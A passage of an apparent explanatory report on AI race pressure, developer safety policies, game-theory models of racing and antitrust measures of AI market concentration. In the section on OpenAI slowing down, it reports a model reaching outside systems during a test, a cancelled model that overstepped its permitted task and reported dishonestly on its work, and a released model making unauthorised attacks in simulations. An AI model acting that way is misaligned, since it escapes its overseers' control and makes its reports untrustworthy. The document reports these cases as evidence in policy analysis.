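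A company's lobbying is the best available evidence of whether it would slow down if its competitors had to. A developer that dislikes the race should support a rule that binds all its competitors. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans from every company that trained very expensive models and did business in the state. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that campaigned against state AI rules and targeted New York legislator Alex Bores. Brockman gave the money as an individual, and the group says it wants one national standard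 instead of separate state rules.

OpenAI now promises to advocate global standards for "determining when and how development should slow or stop". Because supporting the general idea commits the company to little, backing a specific bill with a threshold, an inspector and a penalty would be much stronger evidence that Altman and Brockman mean what they wrote in November.

A company's conduct when it was far ahead is also useful evidence, because race pressure should have been weakest then. OpenAI's record from the winter of 2022–23 is mixed. It waited about seven months after training GPT-4 to release it, when nobody else had anything as good. But that same winter it rushed out ChatGPT, partly, the New York Times reported, because it worried that rivals would release chatbots first. Whether pressure from expected competition is less real is debatable, but it means a longer lead won't necessarily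 make a developer relax.

### OpenAI slows down

In August and September 2026 OpenAI slowed down several times, which race pressure supposedly prevents a developer from doing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, gives two reasons for the first slowdown. In July one of its unreleased models had reached outside systems during a test, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An upcoming model, Astra, also looked as if it might be able to hack well-protected systems without human guidance, an ability OpenAI's rules class as "Critical".

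eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. New monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A cost of that kind is better evidence than the pledge of 2023, because OpenAI has to bear it for as long as the monitoring runs, though the figure is its own.

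The slowdown was short. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and claimed that it surpassed Anthropic's best. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, followed later that month. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called the pace "breakneck".

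On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do and the other of whether it reported honestly on what it had done.

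The cancellation had drawbacks for OpenAI. It came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also pointed out that talk of safety problems had been upsetting investors, which is a reason to doubt sceptics who might call the cancellation a publicity stunt.

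Other evidence suggests the sacrifice was modest. OpenAI's best public model was less than a month old, and the company kept the same base model for later versions. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the gap in its schedule lasted weeks. The timing may also have helped politically, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, as Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. And OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra on sale even though UK AISI had just reported, as Jackson also noted, that the model made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Withdrawing a model that customers already relied on would have been a far bigger sacrifice than cancelling one they had never used.

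OpenAI's conduct disproves the absolute claim that race pressure prevents any developer from slowing down alone. It doesn't disprove the more careful claim that no developer can stop for a year without falling too far behind, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI would stop for that long if its rivals did. Cancelling a release also doesn't necessarily mean slowing research. Jackson argues that the decision was right but shouldn't have been OpenAI's to make, because trailing companies such as Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI have strong incentives to ignore such problems, and only a government could hold them all to the same standard.

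### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' rules take race pressure into account. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards they require. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

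The reasoning behind the clause is that once anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, refusing to give that help protects fewer people. Critics answered that the clause lets the least careful company set the standard. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Fortune (2025) that the race to the bottom was speeding up.

The clause could allow a large cut in safeguards. Suppose, on an invented scale, that OpenAI's safeguards score 100 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 40. OpenAI could drop to 45 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk doesn't prevent this on its own, because the rival has already caused most of the risk and OpenAI's addition may look small. If several developers reason the same way about the same rival, their small additions can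 add up to a large one.

The requirement to announce any adjustment is more useful to outsiders. If OpenAI claims that a rival has forced it to weaken its safeguards, readers can ask for the announcement and for evidence that the rival's system was both dangerous and poorly protected.

Anthropic had a similar clause earlier, in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its responsible scaling policy. It said that if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did so, the company would also acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also says the company's adoption of the rules may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

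The February 2026 version went further and dropped Anthropic's promise to pause on its own. According to TIME, Anthropic now promised to delay development only if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do research on the most capable models. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw the change as a sign that safety methods weren't keeping up. He also worried that, with the fixed thresholds gone, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

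A developer that makes its restraint depend on being ahead has at least said when it would slow down. But Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead and how large the risk is. The later version 3.1 has a similar weakness in its rules for outside review. They become binding when Anthropic has "significantly redacted" a report on a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic decides whether those terms apply.

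A rival's progress can also be a reason to stop competing. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with good values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The charter suggests as a trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years, but leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Readers can test the claim that OpenAI would happily leave the race if it could by asking which current rival would qualify, and why none has.

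### Why more competitors can mean less safety

A race can push developers to take risks that none of them wants. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. The model assumes that firms place enormous value on being first and that a catastrophe would hurt all of them, whoever caused it.

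As the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. This is partly because cutting corners to go faster raises a firm's chance of winning by a larger proportion when it has more rivals. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. If one of two equal firms goes 10 percent faster, its chance rises from 50 to 52.4 percent, an increase of about a twentieth. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10 to 10.9 percent, an increase of nearly a tenth.

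Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five equal firms are racing, that the winner gains 10 if all goes well, and that there is a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20. Even a firm that was sure to win would expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. But a firm that drops out while the other four carry on expects to lose 8. If it stays in, it has a one-in-five chance of winning and expects to lose 6.8, so it races even though it would prefer that no firm did.

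A firm in that position could honestly say that the race is putting pressure on it. It could also sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on AI, because rules that applied to everyone would relieve the pressure. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

But in the same model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too. This counts against the idea that rivals will carry on regardless. The model also complicates requests for more resources, because extra resources always bring AGI sooner but make it safer only when there are few enough firms that reaching it is still worthwhile. With more firms than that, extra resources increase the danger.

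Haste also has causes other than rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the forces behind racing into impatience for the reward, the risk a developer imposes on others, and the contest itself, and only the last of these is race pressure. An impatient monopolist would hurry too, so a developer that blames all its speed on competitors is probably overstating their effect.

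### What developers know about one another

Capability claims add to race pressure because how hard a developer races depends on how close it thinks its rivals are. Emery and colleagues model two developers with randomly drawn capabilities. Each decides how much to invest in safety, and investing more lowers its performance. The better performer is more likely to win, and the race is called decisive if a small lead in performance greatly changes the odds. Under a standard formula for such contests, a developer with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73 percent if it is 10, and 99 percent if it is 50. In a very decisive race, a developer can therefore become almost certain to win by giving up a little safety.

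Emery and colleagues compare races in which capabilities are unknown, each developer knows only its own, or all capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, developers that are far apart compete less, since cutting corners would hardly change who wins, but developers that are level cut corners to get ahead. The second effect is stronger in highly decisive races, so public knowledge makes disaster more likely. In less decisive races, publishing the true gap usually makes the race safer.

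In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, openness was dangerous over a wide range of conditions. They assumed that the tiniest advantage guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a small lead doesn't guarantee victory, and a company in second place can also cause harm. Emery and colleagues find the race more dangerous when the loser's safety matters too, partly because losers tend to be developers who were behind and took bigger risks, and partly because each side relies on the other's caution.

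*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh that also supports openness, because two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. DeepSeek's quick recovery after o1 suggests that the AI race is only moderately decisive. If so, independent testers not only correct developers' exaggerations but may also calm the race, as long as the leaders are not level.

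People seem to behave like the laggards in the model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants who fell behind were driven toward unsafe development. A company that wants looser rules may therefore do harm by telling its own staff and its government that it is losing.

### Why a rival's warning looks like a trick

If developers shared evidence of danger, they might slow down together. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, explains why sharing may not be enough. It models two competing developers, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each developer decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

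A developer gains if its rival stops to deal with a danger, real or not, so the rival has reason to suspect any warning the developer gives. Suppose the rival puts the probability of serious danger at 20 percent and would start the safety project at 50 percent. If it trusts the warning no more than the senator trusted the developer, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, its estimate rises only to 27 percent and it doesn't start the project. If the rival could check the evidence itself, and giving a false warning became risky enough for the developer to raise the ratio to 9, the same warning would raise the rival's estimate to 69 percent, and it would start the project.

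The model's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Developers fear losing their place in the race, so they wait for too high a level of risk before acting, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The second result is that a developer that shares only its most alarming evidence can damage trust in everything it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival receiving it is close to being able to verify it. In practice, that is probably a rival with similar models, which also has the most to gain by continuing to race.

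*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that even a limited disaster would change little unless it changed developers' payoffs, for instance through legal liability for the damage. In a race where the winner takes nearly everything, more fear doesn't reduce the pressure to deploy first. The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence against that prediction, because OpenAI slowed down afterwards. But the incident may have changed OpenAI's payoffs by giving the company more to lose from another one.

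### How the claim can make itself true

When a developer says that the race prevents it from slowing down, it also tells its rivals that at least one competitor will carry on, which is the excuse each of them gives for not slowing down. Anthropic gave every other developer a better reason not to pause when it withdrew its own promise to do so.

The reluctant racers from the payoff table show how this works. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so a reluctant racer holds back only if p is more than two-thirds. Suppose two such developers each put the chance of the other racing at 25 percent, so both hold back. Then one of them tells a newspaper that nobody in the industry will ever slow down. If the other treats this as modest evidence that the first will race, with a likelihood ratio of 2, its estimate of that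 chance rises to 40 percent, above the one-third threshold for holding back. It starts to race, the first developer sees this and follows, and each ends up with 2 instead of 4, even though neither lied or wanted to race.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same argument about countries. It argues that no country is certain to race, and that each is substantially less likely to if the others refrain. It also argues that no true race to AGI had begun by mid-2025, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many of the best models were open to everyone. It takes no position on what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race whatever happens. Whether the opponent is certain to race is the main question, and a developer who claims that "the others will never stop" assumes the answer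 without giving evidence for it.

Developers could describe the same predicament less harmfully by saying "we would slow down if these named companies did". But saying this wouldn't prove much. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in a stag hunt like this one, each player always wants the other to hold back, whether or not it plans to do so itself. In the payoff table, a reluctant racer that intends to race gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival believes the promise and stops. So the rival would need a way to check that the developer had slowed down.

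## Checking claims about market structure

A developer's promise to slow down if its rivals do means little unless the rivals are identified. A developer that wants to appear under heavy competitive pressure can count every company that has ever released a model, while its critics count only the two or three that earn most of the revenue. Both counts can be accurate because each side defines the market differently.

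### One set of firms, two scores

Regulators usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Suppose the same four firms were in a market four times as large, where 75 other firms each held 1 percent. Their shares would fall to 10, 7.5, 5 and 2.5 percent, which would contribute 187.5 points, and the other firms would add 75. The score would be about 263, though nothing about the four firms would have changed.

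The 2023 merger guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC treat a market with a score above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If the two smallest of the four firms merged, the score would rise by 400 in the narrow market, enough for the agencies to presume harm. In the wide market it would rise by 25, and the agencies would probably ignore the merger.

### Who draws the boundary

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook, wrote in 2014 that monopolists describe their market broadly to avoid attention, while small firms describe theirs so narrowly that they dominate it by definition. Google made nearly all its money from search advertising, but it could present itself as one technology company among many, with less than 0.24 percent of a $964 billion market for consumer technology. The owner of the only British restaurant in Palo Alto would tell investors the opposite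 story. (Thiel told Knowledge at Wharton that "Competition Is for Losers", the phrase people remember, was the headline on a newspaper excerpt from his book.)

Economists check this choice with the hypothetical monopolist test. They imagine that one company controls every product in the proposed market. If it could profitably raise prices by a small but lasting amount, typically 5 percent, the market is wide enough. If too many customers would switch to something else, economists widen the market to include those alternatives.

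Suppose that all chatbots cost $20 a month and that serving each customer costs $8. Raising every price to $21 would increase the profit per customer from $12 to $13, so total profit would rise if fewer than one customer in 13, or 7.7 percent, left. If 4 percent would leave, chatbots are a market on their own, and OpenAI can't shrink its market share by counting search engines as competitors. If 15 percent would leave for search engines, the market includes search engines too, and OpenAI can count them.

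The test is hard to apply to chatbots because most people use them for free. As in Meta's case, a regulator would have to ask how many would leave if the service got slightly worse. The test can also mislead when prices are already too high. In 1956 the US Supreme Court accepted that du Pont's cellophane competed with other wrapping materials, which reduced the company's calculated market share from about 75 percent to under 20. Economists have objected ever since that a monopolist raises its price until customers are ready to switch, so its product will always seem to have substitutes.

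The Justice Department lists the test as one of several methods, alongside practical signs such as distinct customers and distinct prices. In *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*, Shapiro (2024) warned that giving the test less weight may weaken enforcement. He helped write the 2010 guidelines, which relied on the test more heavily, so he isn't a neutral judge.

Share prices can also help show which developers compete with each other. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, examined the market reaction to Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, lost 35 and 17 percent of their value within days, while futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 2 and 5 percent. Investors apparently saw the Chinese companies as K3's closest competitors. But other news was moving markets that week, including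 fighting between the United States and Iran, and Taboga doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of K3.

### Four layers

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) divides the AI industry into four layers. A company can face strong competition in one layer and very little in another.

| Layer | What companies typically claim | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
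| Chips | Our biggest customers are designing their own chips | Sales of each kind of chip, and the cost of moving software between them |
| Cloud computing | Developers choose us freely and could leave | Contracts, spending commitments and discounts |
| Models | New competitors appear all the time | Shares of spending and use, and the number of companies that train leading models themselves |
| Applications | Anyone can build a business on our model | How much customers spend on the model developers' own applications |

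Nvidia's annual reports name Amazon, Google and Microsoft as competitors because all three design AI chips. But when the FTC's staff wrote their report, outsiders couldn't buy those chips, only rent them through the owner's cloud. CUDA, the software that millions of programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips, works with no other brand. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, so its customers hadn't replaced it yet. Those figures don't show Nvidia's market share, because sales of other chips may have grown faster.

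For applications, the best figures come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on corporate AI spending by a venture capital firm. The leading model developers now sell coding tools that compete with those of start-ups building on their models, such as Claude and GPT. The report estimates that the developers' tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while everyone else's grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion. Independent companies did grow alongside the developers, as Menlo says, but the developers' share of the coding market rose from roughly a quarter to 71 percent.

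### Why Anthropic's share is 55 percent, or 5.5

In the autumn of 2026, one source put Anthropic's market share at 55 percent and another put it at 5.5 percent. Menlo Ventures measured what businesses spend on direct access to models. OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, counted the requests passing through it. A third source, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), used payment records from Ramp, which provides company credit cards and tracks expenses.

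| Source | What it counts | Result | Who has a stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Business spending on direct access to models, from a survey-based estimate | 2026: Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Menlo has invested in Anthropic |
| Kharazian | US businesses on Ramp that paid each developer that month | October 2026: Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, has invested in both Ramp and SpaceX |
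| OpenRouter | Text requests through its marketplace | Week of 19 October 2026: DeepSeek 26.5%, OpenAI 18.5%, Anthropic 5.5% | Menlo has invested in OpenRouter too |

Menlo's shares give an HHI of about 4,070, far above the line for high concentration, while OpenRouter's give about 1,630, just below it. (Ramp's percentages don't add up to 100, because a business can pay several developers, so they give no HHI.)

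Both numbers for Anthropic can be right. OpenRouter warns that its rankings don't measure users or spending and leave out whatever customers buy directly from a developer. The largest customers have good reason to buy directly, and Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The rankings also count requests equally, whether they cost a dollar or a hundredth of a cent.

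Price differences alone can reverse a ranking of market shares. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 and 23 percent in July. He measured traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. If the other 77 percent cost a tenth as much per token, the four companies would still collect 23 ÷ (23 + 7.7), or about 75 percent of the money. Any of the four could tell a court that together they have less than a quarter of the market, and tell investors that they have three-quarters.

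Menlo's stake deserves attention because it published its report on 3 November, about two weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and the report showed Anthropic's market share rising from 40 to 55 percent. Ramp's data also put Anthropic first, which supports the ranking but not the size of the lead. Ramp's figures have weaknesses too. A company that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud may show up only as an Amazon customer, and the businesses that use Ramp aren't typical. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says the data show that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, but the sample was businesses on Ramp.

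Surveys produce even higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's 55.9 percent for that month with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of those respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and an organisation can use AI regularly without paying for it.

Company accounts should be the best source. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, wrote in August that analysts relied on data like Ramp's because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published its finances. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, have since reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and said that more than half came from businesses. But each company decides what counts as business revenue, and adding up companies' revenues counts some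 money several times. If a customer pays a coding start-up, which pays Anthropic, which pays Amazon, all three companies record revenue.

### Prices and switching

Market shares can't show whether customers would leave if a developer raised its prices. The most careful study of that question is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). It uses price and usage data from OpenRouter up to December 2025, and records of which models individual companies used on Microsoft's Azure cloud from mid-2023 to mid-2025. Two of its four authors work at Microsoft and one works at Amazon, though others can check much of the OpenRouter data because it is public.

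They found that open models cost 87 percent less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. Yet open models' share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell to 25 percent by December. Customers were paying a large premium for something the benchmarks don't measure, perhaps reliability, privacy or habit. Taboga reports that the big four's share dropped to 23 percent within the next seven months, so not everyone kept paying the premium for long. Those four companies' traffic still nearly tripled between January and July 2026, because total traffic grew almost eightfold.

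Estimating how customers respond to price is difficult because better models cost more and attract more use. *State of AI* (2026), which OpenRouter published with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, compared different models and found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. It took this as a sign that closed developers can keep their prices high. Demirer and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing companies that host the same open model on the same day. A host that cut its price by 1 percent got about 1.1 percent more traffic.

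That is a surprisingly weak response for identical products. If it held over the long run, almost any host could raise its price by 5 percent, lose slightly more than 5 percent of its traffic and increase its profit, even when 20 others offered the same model. But customers probably take more than a few days to switch. The hypothetical monopolist test concerns a lasting price rise, so day-to-day estimates like these are a poor substitute for it.

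New releases can also show which developers take customers from each other. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Customers switched easily between Anthropic's own models. Gemini 2.0 Flash had brought in new traffic that month with no visible drop in the use of other models. Demirer and colleagues had no control group, so other events could have affected both results.

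Developers often point out that businesses use several models. In the Azure data, the share of companies doing so rose from about 25 to 50 percent in two years. Most of them still sent more than 90 percent of their traffic to one model, and because OpenAI's models dominated Azure, a company using two models may have had only one supplier. Ramp's figures are more direct. In October 2026, 56.8 percent of its businesses paid for some AI, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, so at least 28.6 percent paid both, or half of those that paid for any AI. Those businesses already have accounts with both developers, so the main obstacle to switching is probably the work of rebuilding their tools. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

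The price of matching GPT-4's abilities fell about a thousandfold in two years, though falling costs may explain much of that. Closed models mostly keep their launch price. Weighted by use, their prices changed in 0.9 percent of weeks, compared with 10.5 percent for open models. The pressure on prices was strongest where several companies could host the same model.

### Many models, few independent makers

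Anyone who says the field is crowded can point to a long list of models. Demirer and colleagues counted 85 companies with models on OpenRouter in December 2025, up from 43 in January. But 75 of the 85 made open models, some by modifying another company's. The other ten kept their models closed, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that number hadn't changed since April.

Some of the ten also depend on one another. The FTC's January 2025 report covers three partnerships between cloud companies and developers, and combines evidence from the companies' internal documents with publicly reported sums.

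| Partnership | Reported investment | What the developer agreed to spend on its partner's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The staff called this circular spending, because much of the investment goes back to the investor as payment for computing. Anthropic had agreed to spend more with Google than Google had reportedly invested in it. The cloud companies also received shares of revenue, and in some cases exclusive rights or a say in decisions. At least one contract effectively stopped a developer from launching a model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. Moving to another cloud could mean breaking commitments and rewriting software for different chips.

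The internal documents are more revealing than the contracts, because the companies wrote many of them for their own use. At least one company believed that only a few companies could surpass the best existing models, and that a cloud partnership was an important way to get enough computing power. That belief is hard to reconcile with a claim that anyone can enter the market. At least one company had said publicly that its investment and the developer's cloud spending were separate deals. In the documents, several companies appeared to see the two as linked, and one cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud contract first among its reasons for a partnership.

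A partnership can also keep a company from becoming a competitor. Executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to pay for their own models as well as their partner's. But all three cloud companies do develop models, so each invests in its partner, supplies it and competes with it. Microsoft has named OpenAI as a competitor.

These ties can make the HHI misleading. Menlo counts Anthropic and Google as separate firms. If Google controlled Anthropic, the two would count as one firm with a 64 percent share, and the HHI would rise from about 4,070 to about 5,060. Google owns a minority stake without voting rights, so the right figure is between the two, probably nearer the lower one.

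The FTC's documents go up to September 2024, and its staff wrote that they had not done a formal economic analysis of the market. Some of the exclusivity has since loosened. For example, Azure began offering Anthropic's models. But Amazon now has a stake in OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so the developers may have more suppliers to choose from while also sharing more owners.

### When the lead keeps changing hands

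Developers often cite how quickly the leader changes. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point, and none of the ten most used models in December was on sale in February. Customers had better models to switch to, and a developer that stopped improving would have lost them.

The same turnover makes it expensive to enter. A lead that lasts a few months has to pay for itself in a few months, and then the developer must train another model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. (High estimates also help a company that is asking investors for money.)

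Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers together earn $12 billion a year from frontier models before training costs, and that each must spend $3 billion a year on training to keep up. If they share the income equally, the market can support four developers. Those four could overtake one another every month, and there would still be no room for a fifth, because each developer's income would fall to $2.4 billion and all five would lose money. If training costs doubled, the market could support only two. Rules that made development more expensive would have a similar effect.

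What turnover shows about a market therefore depends on who the new leaders are. If the same few companies keep trading places, they are competing hard with one another, but outsiders may still be unable to join them. DeepSeek is the best evidence that outsiders can join. A Chinese hedge fund finances the company, which said that training the base model for R1 cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, though later analysts doubted its claims of low costs. By October 2026, DeepSeek had the largest share of requests on OpenRouter. Moonshot, however, had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them.

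## How regulators and courts weigh what interested companies say

OpenRouter's rankings are public, but seeing a developer's own sales records usually takes legal power. Antitrust officials and judges have that power, and they have decades of experience hearing companies describe their rivals. Many of their rules for weighing such descriptions come from merger cases, because companies that want to merge have a reason to say that plenty of competitors will remain.

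### The agencies' ranking of evidence

*Analytical, Economic, and Evidentiary Tools*, a chapter of the Justice Department and FTC's 2023 Merger Guidelines, explains how officials weigh the information merging companies give them.

| Evidence from the merging companies | Weight |
|---|---|
| Ordinary-course documents, which the company made to run its business | More than later material |
| Material made once the company expected a review | Less |
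| Predictions that competition will be fine | Less, whenever someone wrote them |
| Testimony from employees with a stake, if it contradicts the business records | Typically less than the records |
| Plans to raise prices, drop products or cut research after the merger | Potentially a great deal |
| The absence of such plans, or a promise not to do these things | Little |

The likelihood ratio explains the apparent inconsistency between the last two rows. A written plan to raise prices after a merger is a statement against the company's interest, but any company can leave such a plan out of its files, so its absence is weak evidence.

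The ranking also covers customers, and officials keep in mind that a customer may not want to contradict a supplier it depends on. A start-up whose product runs on Claude or GPT is in that position when asked about Anthropic or OpenAI.

The guidelines are still in force. In February 2025 Ferguson told the FTC's staff that the agency would use them until it adopted revisions, and no replacement seems to have followed. The FTC quoted him as saying that constant turnover "undermines agency credibility". The guidelines don't bind judges, though. *Considering Judicial Treatment Of The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025) found that courts mostly cited them for basic points that earlier versions also contained.

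The same reasoning applies outside merger cases. The White House asked for proposals in February 2025, and Lehane wrote his letter about America's narrowing lead in March. If OpenAI's researchers assessed DeepSeek for their managers in January, when R1 came out, that assessment would be better evidence than the letter.

### Evidence a company can arrange

In 1981 and 1982, Hospital Corporation of America, the country's largest for-profit hospital chain, bought two companies and ended up owning or managing 5 of the 11 hospitals in the Chattanooga, Tennessee, area. After the FTC began investigating, one of the five cancelled its management contract, and the chain wanted the FTC to exclude that hospital from the count.

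In *Hospital Corporation of America v. Federal Trade Commission*, Posner (1986) held for a federal appeals court that the FTC could ignore a hospital's cancellation of its contract with the hospital chain. The hospital had initiated the cancellation, but the chain let it go with what Posner called "unaccustomed mildness". The chain had sued three other hospitals that tried to leave, none of them in a market where regulators were likely to object to its purchases. Posner wrote that this kind of evidence deserves "little or no weight" if the party relying on it could have manipulated it.

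A second appeals court made clear that nobody has to prove manipulation. In 2001 Chicago Bridge & Iron bought the tank business of Pitt-Des Moines, which for a decade had been its only competitor in building liquefied natural gas tanks in the United States. Chicago Bridge later argued that foreign companies were entering the market and winning contracts. In *Chicago Bridge & Iron Company N.V. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Dennis, 2008), the court answered that Chicago Bridge could have refused to bid, or demanded harsh terms, so that newcomers would win a few contracts. The company objected that there was no evidence it had done so, but the court thought this irrelevant because the opportunity to do so was enough.

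Bayes' rule shows why the opportunity matters. Suppose a newcomer would win a given contract 40 percent of the time if the market were open and 5 percent of the time if it were closed. A newcomer's win then has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of an open market. Once the leading company knows that officials are watching, it can sit out some contests, and newcomers might win 35 percent of the time even in a closed market. The ratio falls to about 1.1, whether or not the company sat out this particular contest. (The percentages are invented.)

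The rule is hard on an honest company whose market opens up during an investigation. Dennis accepted that later evidence can be useful and reviewed the foreign bids anyway, but found only one contract that Chicago Bridge might have lost on the merits. Under a fairer version of the rule, courts would consider how much it would have cost the company to arrange the evidence. One lost contract would fail this test, because letting a rival win it is a cheap way to protect an $84 million purchase, but Meta's spending on Reels would pass.

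AI developers could easily arrange a good deal of evidence in their favour. A developer under investigation could cut the price of an old model, let a second cloud company offer its models, or stop enforcing an exclusive contract. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board while officials were examining the partnership. Each of these may be a sincere business decision. To test that, an official should look for the same behaviour before the investigation began, or in countries where nobody was investigating.

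Both appeals courts were reviewing the FTC's own decisions and asked only whether its reading of the evidence was reasonable. That deference will matter less in future. Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reports that the FTC now challenges mergers only in federal court, where it has to persuade a judge who weighs the evidence afresh.

### "Accessible luxury"

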